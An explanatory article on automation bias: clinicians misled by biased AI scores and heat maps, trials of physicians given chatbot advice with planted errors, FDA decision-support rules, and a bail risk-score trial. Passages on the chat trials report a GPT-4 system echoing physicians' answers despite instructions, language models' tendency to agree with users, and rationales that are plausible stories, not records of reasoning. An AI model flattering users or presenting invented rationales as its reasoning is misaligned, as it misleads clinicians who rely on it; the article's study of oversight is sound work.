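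These averages probably understate how strongly the biased scores misled clinicians, because they cover all three diagnoses and the bias affected only one. If accuracy on the other two stayed at baseline, an overall fall of 11.3 points would mean a fall of about 34 points on the biased diagnosis. The averages also don't show how often clinicians corrected the AI's errors, because they include judgements on which the AI was right.

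Most of the damage from the biased scores came from participants diagnosing diseases the patients didn't have, which makes sense because all three biases pushed scores up. The experiment did not test a bias that pushed scores down, and its heat maps would have been little help against one. A model that missed pneumonia would have given a score below 50, and no heat map would have appeared.

Few people benefited from a warning that the researchers thought was obvious. One possible reason is that nearly 67% of participants did not know that AI models could be systematically biased, according to Healthcare Dive. Someone who doesn't know this may assume that the odd colours mark something useful to the software. The researchers also suggested that clinicians might need more practice with explanations, or that text might work better than images. Experienced staff with a real patient might do better,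 since the participants were answering a web survey and were younger than the average clinician, with a median age of 34.

Clinicians who spot a bad score and ignore it still have to rely on their own judgement, which was wrong about a quarter of the time. The heat maps gave participants some of the reasons for a score, but nobody told them where the model went wrong. A note saying that the model gives everyone over 80 a high pneumonia score would have needed no interpretation and might well have helped more, but no group in the experiment received one.

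### How a heat map is made

Jabbour and colleagues used Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which works on neural networks that pass an image through a series of layers. The last layer that still preserves position produces a set of coarse grids, A₁, A₂ and so on. Each grid records how strongly one learned pattern is present in each part of the image.

To explain a pneumonia score, the software calculates how much the score would rise if each value in a grid rose slightly. The average of these numbers over a grid is that grid's weight, α. At each position, the software then adds up the weighted values and replaces any negative total with zero:

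heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Finally, it enlarges the result to the size of the X-ray and turns the numbers into colours.

Suppose a network had only two grids, one for thin bone with a weight of 0.8 and one for cloudy lung with a weight of 0.1. At a collarbone where the grids' values are 0.9 and 0, the heat is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. At a cloudy patch of lung where the values are 0 and 0.9, the heat is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the collarbone lights up and the lung stays dark. The clinician sees only the colours. The labels are part of this example, and a real network has many more grids, none of them labelled.

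*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) points out that a heat map shows where in the image the evidence for a score lay, but not what the evidence was. If the map highlights the lower part of a lung, the model may have detected fluid, an old scar, or the shadow of a breast, which would indicate the patient's sex. Jenna Wiens, a senior member of the Michigan team, gives the example of a model trained on data in which women are underdiagnosed with heart failure, which could learn to treat being female as a sign of low risk. The heat map for such a model might highlight areas that look medically sensible. The error in the bone example was easy to catch because the location alone revealed it.

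The map may also misrepresent how the model works. Nicolson and colleagues cite research that found many such methods produced explanations that did not depend on the model they were supposed to explain. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a similar problem with LIME, a method that approximates a complex model with a simpler one around a single case. Researchers applied LIME to three networks that classified brain scans by stage of dementia, each with an accuracy above 82%. It marked partly different brain regions for each network. The networks may have used different regions, or LIME may have approximated some of them badly, and a doctor who sees only one map can't tell which.

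### Later studies and other kinds of explanation

There are alternatives to heat maps. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical imaging AI. The table shows the three most common types of explanation, and some studies used more than one.

| Type of explanation | What a clinician might see beside a pneumonia score | Studies |
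|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A heat map, or a list of how much each feature added to the score | 37 |
| Example | Similar X-rays with known diagnoses, or an altered version of this X-ray that would have scored low | 11 |
| Concept | Findings a radiologist would name, such as fluid or cloudiness | 6 |

Clinicians generally like explanations. Trust or confidence rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly. But only six studies directly tested safety, for example by including cases that the AI got wrong. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they did harm, one found no effect, and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, ten clinicians accepted the AI's answer in 86% of the cases it had misclassified.

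The review also counts 23 of 34 studies as showing better decisions, but this figure overstates how much explanations help. One of the 23 tested 35 neurosurgeons on 25 brain scans. The surgeons were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction, and the further 0.8 points with the heat map could easily be chance.

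More information did not reliably help either. In a study of 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, accuracy fell as the explanations became more detailed. In another study, 92 radiologists made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and heat maps, with or without added numbers, did not reduce their over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The researchers had designed these explanations by hand, so faulty heat-map software can't account for the result.

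One possible reason is that people don't examine explanations closely. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites an experiment in which people took the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of judging what it contained. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Ud Din and colleagues report that the doctors paid no more attention to the explanations when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

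Some findings suggest that explanations help. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, describes one that deliberately gave clinicians both right and wrong recommendations. Those who got explanations were better overall at accepting the right ones and rejecting the wrong ones. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% with heat maps. But only three radiologists took part, and they had already read every scan once without the heat maps, so the second look may account for part of the gain.

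Ud Din and colleagues are more hopeful about explanations that use examples and concepts, since clinicians can use these to compare possibilities instead of looking at a highlighted area. In one small study, 16 readers improved from 78.8% to 80.9% when they saw similar past cases. In another, ten readers did better when the software presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis. This mechanism seems plausible to me only if the comparison gives the reader a reason to doubt the AI, and the evidence is still limited.

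 The largest study of example-based explanations had 118 participants, but they were not medical experts, and its main results concerned understanding, trust and satisfaction.

Clinicians' preferences are also a poor guide to what protects patients. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the types of explanation in the survey.

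### Differences between clinicians

An average can hide that an explanation helps one clinician and misleads another. Nicolson and colleagues asked nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. They did this for 65 images, first on their own, then with a model's estimate, and then with the estimate and an explanation. The explanation matched parts of the image to parts of images from the model's training data.

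The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate, and to 14.3 with the explanation as well, although the second drop could be due to chance. With explanations, six of the ten participants did better and four did worse. The largest improvement was 7.1 days, by a participant whose agreement with the model rose from 49% of images to 98%. The largest increase in error was 4.6 days. Another participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". That participant's agreement fell from 97% to 69%, and their average error rose by 4.4 days.

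On this task the model was much more accurate than the people, with an average error of 9.4 days on its own. If the explanations persuaded people to follow the model more closely, their estimates would probably improve even if they had understood nothing. Nicolson and colleagues therefore also measured how often participants moved towards the model's estimate when it was better than their own first one, and did not when it was worse. This share rose from 65.8% to 69.2%, which again could be chance.

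Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit from the explanations, though with ten participants only a very strong pattern would have shown up. Those who benefited tended to say afterwards that the explanations had been helpful, so a hospital could perhaps let staff try explanations on cases with known answers and then turn them off if they don't help.

Reliance also varies a lot between studies. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice of any kind. The tasks in the two studies differed too much to show whether the gap was due to profession.

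### Testing the model instead

Some researchers conclude that hospitals should worry less about explaining models and more about testing them. Nicolson and colleagues quote an argument that rigorous validation, meaning tests on data from inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed, is a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. One of their participants wrote that it was explanation enough if the algorithm "has been proven to be accurate".

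The biased pneumonia model is a good example for this side. Anyone who compared its scores with the true diagnoses of patients over 80 would have found the problem quickly. A clinician who sees one patient at a time would have a much harder time finding it, especially since the model will be right about every patient over 80 who has pneumonia.

A test measures a model's average accuracy, but the clinician has to decide about one patient. A model that is right for 95% of patients over 80 is wrong for one in 20, and the test result doesn't identify which one. The patient may also differ from those in the test in a way that nobody thought to check. Hildt writes that users who can't understand a model will find it difficult to know when to rely on it and when to follow their own judgement.

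Hildt also describes software, developed by researchers in Copenhagen, that analysed emergency calls and raised an alert when it detected signs of a cardiac arrest. In tests on recorded calls, it recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cases than those who did not. The software gave no reasons for its alerts, and Hildt suggests that this may have made dispatchers reluctant to trust it. However, nobody has studied why they ignored the alerts, and false alarms may have mattered just as much.

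I think the reply is right about what tests leave out, but it doesn't follow that explanations fill the gap.

 

Jabbour and colleagues tested explanations on individual cases, where they are supposed to be most useful, and the heat maps did not help. Explanations may be more useful to the people who test a model. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. A closer look at how it worked showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death. An accuracy test in the same hospital would not have raised concern, because the visits did predict death there, but the model could fail wherever priests visit for other reasons. A developer with time to examine the whole model can find this kind of problem, but a doctor on a night shift probably can't.

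### The US rule on independent review

US law treats much medical software as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some decision-support software. The current guidance on this exemption is FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 29 January 2026 to replace a version from earlier that month. It is not legally binding, but it sets out how the agency interprets the law. To be exempt, software must meet four conditions:

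1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as continuous glucose readings.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on those recommendations.

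The X-ray model in the Michigan experiment would fail the first condition, so no explanation could exempt it. The experiment is still relevant because the fourth condition assumes something similar, that professionals who can see the basis for a recommendation will use their own judgement.

The FDA asks for much more than a heat map. It recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, what inputs it needs, what data they built it on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag relevant unknowns for each patient, such as missing data. With this information, doctors can learn the reasons for a recommendation, what information the system lacks and where it tends to be wrong. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, based on the patient's records. The FDA still classes it as a device,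 even though its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, because doctors can't see which inputs it considers or which of them influenced the recommendation.

The guidance also takes automation bias into account. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review anything. In other respects the FDA has become more lenient, and its January update allows more products onto the market without FDA review, according to *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. For example, software that offers only one recommendation does not strictly meet the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

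The evidence gives little support to the rule's assumption. Ud Din and colleagues call the idea that any explanation improves safety "empirically unsupported". The fourth condition concerns what the software is intended to enable, and does not require developers to show that professionals actually catch errors. The guidance says only that some developers may need to test usability.

The rule is easier to defend for software that applies a published guideline, because a doctor can look up the guideline and check whether it fits the patient. But people don't always check when they can. The FDA lists drug interaction warnings among the functions that can be exempt, and the medical students in the prescribing experiment followed most of the false warnings, although they could have looked up the medicines. Qualified doctors might do better, and none of these studies tested the full set of information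 that the FDA recommends.

Before selling the software, developers could test whether professionals who can review the basis for a recommendation really do so. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the clinician's final decision, then counting the changes for the worse as well as the corrections. To show whether professionals review the basis, the test would also need some planted errors among the cases.

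## Physicians advised by a chatbot with planted errors

A chatbot gives a doctor much more to read than a risk score or a heat map does. Given a description of a patient, ChatGPT can list possible diagnoses, give the evidence for and against each, and suggest further tests. It runs on a large language model, which is software trained on a vast amount of text to write text. Its advice comes with reasons in ordinary language, which might help doctors notice when the reasons are bad.

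### The trial in Pakistan

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, later published in NEJM AI, reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes. They could use the usual medical references and choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

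Half of the physicians got ChatGPT's recommendations unchanged and free of errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. Three physicians then graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. The reasoning score covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

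| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six vignettes | Adjusted difference, in points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The middle column mixes three vignettes with good advice and three with bad advice. If these physicians did as well as the other group when the advice was good, they averaged about 62% on both measures when it was bad. So they reached the right diagnosis in most of the vignettes with planted errors, which is better than the Cologne radiologists did. But the physicians in Pakistan didn't have to look at the advice, and according to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT. Those who read the bad advice probably did worse than 62%.

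Every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether those given flawed advice did worse than they would have without AI. The 14-point gap is between physicians whose advice was all good and physicians whose advice was half bad. If the physicians would have scored 75% without AI, about what American doctors scored in two similar trials, then good advice raised their score by about 10 points per vignette and bad advice lowered it by about 13. On those numbers, ChatGPT would help overall as long as fewer than about 43% of its recommendations contained an error this serious. This estimate is rough because the 75% comes from other doctors, but it illustrates how a trial can show serious harm from an AI's errors without showing that doctors should stop using the AI.

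### Whether any wrong information would do the same

In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu objected that any wrong information misleads people. If a textbook had contained the same errors, the physicians might have made the same mistakes, and nobody would have called it automation bias.

The trial can't rule this out, because the researchers didn't give another group the same errors under a different label, such as a note from a colleague. The scores also don't show how much checking anyone did. A physician could have looked up the chatbot's wrong suggestion, found nothing against it and accepted it, and too little checking would not explain that mistake.

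The objection changes little for a hospital that counts on its doctors to catch a chatbot's errors. The hospital needs to know how many errors get through, because a wrong diagnosis is just as bad for the patient if a textbook would have misled the doctor too. But the objection does matter for choosing a remedy. If doctors believe bad advice because it comes from a machine, teaching them about the machine's weaknesses should help, but if they have no other way of knowing the answer, they need a second source of information. The errors hurt these physicians' scores even though they had taken a course that covered critical evaluation, which points weakly towards the need for a second source. The evidence would be stronger if the trial had included physicians without the course, since the errors might have hurt their scores much more.

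### A warning from three other models

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial by the same team, with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. According to the registry copy on DecenTrialz, physicians needed at least ten hours of training with a language model to take part. They again worked through six vignettes and could choose whether to consult the chatbot's advice, which contained serious planted errors in three cases. This time both groups got the errors, and only one group got a warning system as a second source.

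The warning system had two parts. A notice gave ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, so that physicians would start with realistic expectations. Then, for each case, the screen showed an accuracy score for the recommendation and a traffic light in a matching colour. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families, so ratings of 90, 80 and 40 out of 100 would appear as 70.

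Physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed vignettes, they scored about 15 points higher on each of those. The interval is wide, though, and a gain of only 1.4 points would be disappointing for a system that runs three extra models.

Neither part of the warning gave a medical reason, such as a blood test the chatbot had overlooked. A red light gives the physician information about the system's reliability, namely that this recommendation is more likely than usual to be wrong. The physician still has to work out what is wrong and what the right answer is, but knows which cases deserve the time. That knowledge may be what doctors lack. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations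 and rejected about one in six of the right ones, even though they trusted the wrong ones less on average.

The trial tested the general notice and the case-by-case light together, so it is unclear whether the notice contributed anything. Skitka's students underestimated their aid's reliability and still followed its wrong instructions, which gives some reason to think that the light produced most of the improvement. The overall score also combines corrections with wrong overrides, so it could have risen even if false alarms led physicians to reject some good recommendations.

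This kind of warning probably works better on planted errors than it would on real ones in a hospital. The researchers wrote the errors into the advice, so there is no particular reason to expect other models to make them too. When ChatGPT itself makes a mistake, perhaps because the case resembles a more common disease, models trained on much the same text may make the same mistake. The light would then be green, giving the physician more reason to accept the wrong answer. A trial that used real errors, as Taib and colleagues did with mammograms, would show how often this happens.

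### Combining two opinions

Another approach is to have the physician and the AI each analyse the case and then compare their answers. It grew out of a study by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, which gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and found that it hardly helped them. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score among the 50 physicians was 76% for those with GPT-4 and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it.

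In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) used the same vignettes and scoring with a customised version of GPT-4. Their 70 American physicians had an hour for up to six cases. One group saw the AI's analysis before writing their own. The other group answered first, using only conventional resources, then pasted their answers into the system and could revise them. For both groups, the system could then produce a table of the diagnoses, showing whether the physician, the AI or both had proposed each one, with a critique of each in a sentence or two.

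Physicians who saw the AI's opinion before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's opinion, though part of that improvement may be due to looking at the case twice. The difference between 85% and 82% could be chance. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the physicians who used it. Everett and colleagues credit the custom design for the improvement over the 2024 trial, but fewer physicians in this trial were new to generative AI (8%, compared with about a third in the earlier one).

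This trial had no planted errors, and agreeing with the AI usually helped, so it provides little evidence of how well the table helps physicians catch mistakes. In the group that answered before seeing the AI's opinion, the physician's score on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after they saw it, and fell in 12. A hospital would also want to know how dangerous those 12 changes were.

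The order of the opinions affected the AI too. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician answered first, compared with 3% when the AI did. Its instructions were to ignore the physician's answers, but it seems to have been influenced anyway. Language models tend to agree with the user, partly because people reward agreement during training. A physician who has made a mistake and asks for a second opinion may therefore get the same mistake back, with arguments supporting it. A hospital could avoid this fairly easily by having the model analyse the case before anyone shows it the physician's answer.

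The AI's written reasons exposed an error at least once. The AI stated that a patient had a fever, and a physician objected that the vignette did not say so. The AI then corrected itself, citing the recorded temperature of 99.6°F, which is below the usual cutoff of 100.4°F. The physician could catch the error because the explanation included a specific fact to check against the vignette, which a sentence such as "the overall picture suggests an infection" does not.

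All of these trials used written cases, as did most other randomised studies of language models in diagnosis, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Doctors may behave differently with a patient in the room. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, checked whether physicians who had a chatbot's assessment copied it into their notes. A classifier could barely tell their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and the two groups did not differ significantly in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is reassuring about blind copying, but it also means that any good advice the chatbot gave on those decisions had no detectable effect.

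### When patients' outcomes contradict the system

Physicians might also learn how reliable a system is from what happens to their patients. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians, who treated imaginary patients for a made-up disease called Lyndsay syndrome. Each physician saw 60 patients, one at a time. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as less sensitive. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

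In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whether or not they were labelled "highly sensitive". The physicians treated 89% of the patients with that label but only 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

At these rates, the average physician would have seen roughly the following.

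| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" |
|---|---|---|
| Patients treated, out of 30 | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Recovered with the drug | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Recovered without the drug | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| All recoveries | 19.4 | 14.4 |

Among patients who got the drug, 70% recovered in both groups. But the "highly sensitive" group had five more recoveries, only because the physician followed the label and gave that group the drug more often. A physician who remembers just the number of recoveries will therefore conclude that the AI was right. To find the error, the physician has to compare the recovery rates of treated patients, which means keeping four running totals in mind over 60 patients. This is hard, and it would be much harder in a real clinic, with months between treatment and outcome.

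In the second experiment, 118 physicians could give patients a drug that had no effect, since 70% recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct rating for both was zero. Because they left only between six and seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, they had little chance to see how well such patients did without the drug.

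The physicians' trust may have been reasonable at the start, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody told them whether the AI had been tested. Vinas and colleagues point out that doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to, and that physicians trained in clinical research might have been more willing to experiment. That could explain why the physicians followed the labels, but it does less to justify the ratings they gave after seeing 60 outcomes. In the first experiment, neither their general attitude to AI nor their view of this AI's reliability predicted how closely they followed it.

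These experiments are a good reason to tell doctors directly how reliable a system is, as the traffic light did, instead of hoping they will learn it on the job. Someone with access to all the records could compare the recovery rates in minutes.

### The same advice with and without a written explanation

NEJM Clinician calls the danger of plausible-sounding errors a "fluency trap", in which people take smooth, confident writing as a sign that the content is right. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, fluent text plausibly makes automation bias more likely, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. The chatbot trial in Pakistan didn't either, because every recommendation came as fluent text. A direct test has to give people the same recommendation with and without the explanation.

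Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, describe an experiment outside medicine. It used entries to a 2024 global health challenge from MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose. The researchers had 228 evaluators decide whether 48 of the entries should go through to the next round. The evaluators made some decisions without AI, some with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, and some with the recommendation and a written rationale. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper on the same experiment, reports 3,002 decisions.

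Grad-CAM at least calculates the colours of its heat map from the network that produced the score, whereas a language model writes its rationale as it writes everything else, by predicting likely text. Lane and colleagues warn that the result is a plausible story, not a record of how the model reached its recommendation. An evaluator could read it closely and still learn nothing about why GPT-4 rejected the proposal.

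The rationales changed evaluators' decisions mainly on screening criteria that called for personal judgement. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on one of these subjective criteria, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if they saw a rationale. On objective criteria, which evaluators could verify, the rationale made no significant difference. Experts were swayed as much as everyone else, although "expert" here meant someone connected with MIT Solve, not necessarily someone who knew the proposal's field.

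Mouse tracking showed that evaluators who clicked around more when the AI recommended rejection on an objective criterion were more likely to override it, especially when the recommendation came with a rationale. Perhaps the rationale gave them specific claims to look up, like the fever in the American trial. People who already disagreed may also have been looking for material to justify themselves.

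The 2026 version of the working paper compares the decisions with those of a panel of experts. Its main finding, reported by Wright (2026) in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, is that bare recommendations improved the decisions and recommendations with rationales did not. The rationales made people more likely to follow advice to reject, including when it was wrong. This lowered the correction rate in the accuracy formula, and people turned down more proposals that the experts would have advanced. The researchers think evaluators read the persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

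The size of this effect is uncertain. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports roughly 75% agreement with the AI for both kinds of advice, compared with 54% among people who never saw it, so most of the increase came from the recommendation itself. The 2025 conference paper also reported that evaluators with either kind of advice did better than the human-only group, and that the rationales added nothing. It is therefore safer to conclude that the rationales failed to help than that they wiped out the whole gain. Four experts also judged which answers were correct, and nobody yet knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

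It is also uncertain how far the result applies to medicine, but some evidence points the same way. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a study in Nature Medicine in which primary care physicians and laypeople judged images of skin lesions. Some saw only an AI prediction, while others saw an explanation by a language model. The study suggests that explanations can sometimes do more harm than good.

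Lane's team has suggested showing the reasons for accepting a proposal beside the reasons for rejecting it. A reader would then have to think about which of two fluent but contradictory texts to believe. The experiment did not test this.

### What stronger models change

Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and today's models are much better at diagnosis. *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (RARE Daily, 2026) reports that a system called DeepRare outperformed experienced specialists at identifying rare diseases from complex lists of symptoms. DeepRare also links its explanations to medical evidence, which doctors can check if they have time.

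As models improve, the share of errors in these trials becomes less realistic, since no hospital would use a chatbot that was badly wrong in half of its cases. Doctors also have less room to improve on the advice.

Improving a model doesn't make people better at catching its remaining errors. Those errors are likely to be in harder cases, and a stronger model may produce more convincing arguments for them. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon suggesting that motivating people to check an AI gets harder and more expensive as its failures become rare.

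Patients could still be better off with a more accurate model, even if doctors became worse at catching its errors. If a model is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and doctors correct 62% of the errors, 38 get through. If a better model is wrong in only ten cases and the doctors' correction rate has halved to 31%, about seven get through. All of that improvement would come from the model. To reduce the number further, a hospital would have to find out which cases those seven were.

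## The Dane County bail experiment

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Imai, Jiang and colleagues describe what they believe is the first randomised trial of how an algorithmic risk score affects judges' decisions in real cases. The trial took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. The score is much easier to understand than the software in the medical studies, because it adds up points for nine facts about the arrested person.

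### A score that a judge can read

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) estimates how an arrested person will behave if released before trial. R Street Institute (2023) lists its nine inputs:

- age at the current arrest
- whether the current offence is violent
- whether another charge was pending at the time of the offence
- an earlier misdemeanour conviction
- an earlier felony conviction
- an earlier violent conviction
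- missed court dates in the past two years
- missed court dates before that
- an earlier sentence to jail or prison

Race and gender are not inputs. According to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, each factor earns points that reflect how strongly it is related to the outcome. Software converts the points into two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing a court date and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also uses the points to flag an elevated risk of a new violent arrest.

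A separate formula, the Decision Making Framework, turns these results into a recommendation. The scoring is the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own framework to fit its laws, its resources and the amount of risk it will accept. Within a jurisdiction, the same inputs always produce the same recommendation. In the version Arizona Courts publish, the violence flag and certain charges, such as robbery, lead directly to a recommendation of the strictest release conditions. In other cases, staff look up the two six-point scores in a grid. Dane County's framework recommends either cash bail, which the person must deposit before leaving jail, or a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return to court.

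Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires courts to show the person's result on each of the nine factors in every report, so a judge who sees a risk score of 5 for missing court dates can check which facts produced it. The company behind COMPAS, another risk score, does not disclose its specific factors.

In Dane County, officials called commissioners hold the first bail hearings. Jason Hanson, who held the great majority of them during the trial, read the PSA closely. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) describes how he used the printout. He started with the score for missed court dates and the recent missed dates behind it, then checked for a pending case, then looked at the score for new arrests. He gave little weight to the violence flag, partly because a yes-or-no answer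 seemed too coarse. He also questioned its definition of a violent crime, which covered laws with words such as "shove" but, according to him, did not cover firing a gun into a building. He doubted that the framework was based on evidence.

Judge Nicholas McNamara, who reviewed some bail decisions later in the process, also paid little attention to the violence flag, in his case because he didn't know how it was calculated. The PSA's website explained the calculation, so publishing a formula evidently doesn't ensure that its users will learn it.

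### Even and odd cases

A typical hearing lasted three to seven minutes. The commissioner read the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, heard from a prosecutor and a public defender, then decided. The defender might mention the person's job, family or years in the county, none of which the PSA uses.

Staff calculated the PSA in every case, but the commissioner received the printout only when the case number was even. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence as cases came in, so nobody could choose which printouts the commissioner received. The experiment ran from mid-2017 until the end of 2019.

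The printout was a prominent part of the hearing. Hanson often asked the lawyers why they wanted something other than what it recommended, and a member of staff usually mentioned it if nobody else did. Associated Press (2019) describes a hearing before another commissioner, Brian Asmus. The defendant had three pending misdemeanour cases, one involving an attack on his fiancée, and had missed a court date. Asmus called it "a close call" and ordered a signature bond, saying he would go along with the PSA.

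*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 cases from the first year, counting only each person's first case. The counts in the table come from the paper's 2024 version. "Released" means the commissioner ordered a signature bond. Some of these people stayed in jail for other reasons, such as an immigration hold, and some people with cash bail paid it and went home.

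| PSA recommendation and commissioner's decision | Score hidden (943 cases) | Score shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Release recommended, released | 510 | 543 |
| Release recommended, cash bail set | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail recommended, released | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail recommended, cash bail set | 149 | 173 |
| Decision differed from the recommendation | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The commissioner agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 75.5% of cases when he saw the score and 69.9% when it was hidden, a difference of about 5.6 percentage points (standard error 2.0). Most of the agreement therefore had nothing to do with deference, although someone who looked only at the cases where he saw the score might suspect automation bias.

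When the commissioner departed from the recommendation, he was usually more lenient. In cases where he saw the score, he rejected 48% of the recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for release. A table in the Dane County Community Justice Council's *Public Safety Assessment PSA Visualizations* (2021) shows the same tendency across about 8,000 cases. The PSA recommended a signature bond in 57% of them, and commissioners ordered one in 71%.

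The score hardly changed how many people got cash bail (25.2% without it and 25.6% with it), but it changed who got it. Greiner and colleagues found that when the commissioner saw the printout, people with low scores tended to get more lenient decisions and people with high scores harsher ones. The type and amount of bail also varied less. Among people with the violence flag, 57% got a signature bond when the score was hidden and 43% when it was shown, even though Hanson said he paid the flag little attention. He may have been responding to their other scores, which were probably also high, or the flag may have influenced him more than he realised.

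### Counting errors that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of error. A commissioner can release someone who is then arrested again, or set cash bail for someone who would not have been arrested again if released. Court records show the first error but not the second, because nobody sees what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Researchers call this the selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes they can observe.

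Here is a hypothetical example with 1,000 hearings in each group.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Released, then a new arrest | 200 | 190 |
| Released, no new arrest | 550 | 560 |
| Cash bail | 250 | 250 |

With the score hidden, the judge made between 200 and 450 errors. The total is 200 if everyone given cash bail would have been arrested again, and 450 if none of them would have. No amount of extra data on these hearings would show where the true total lies in that range.

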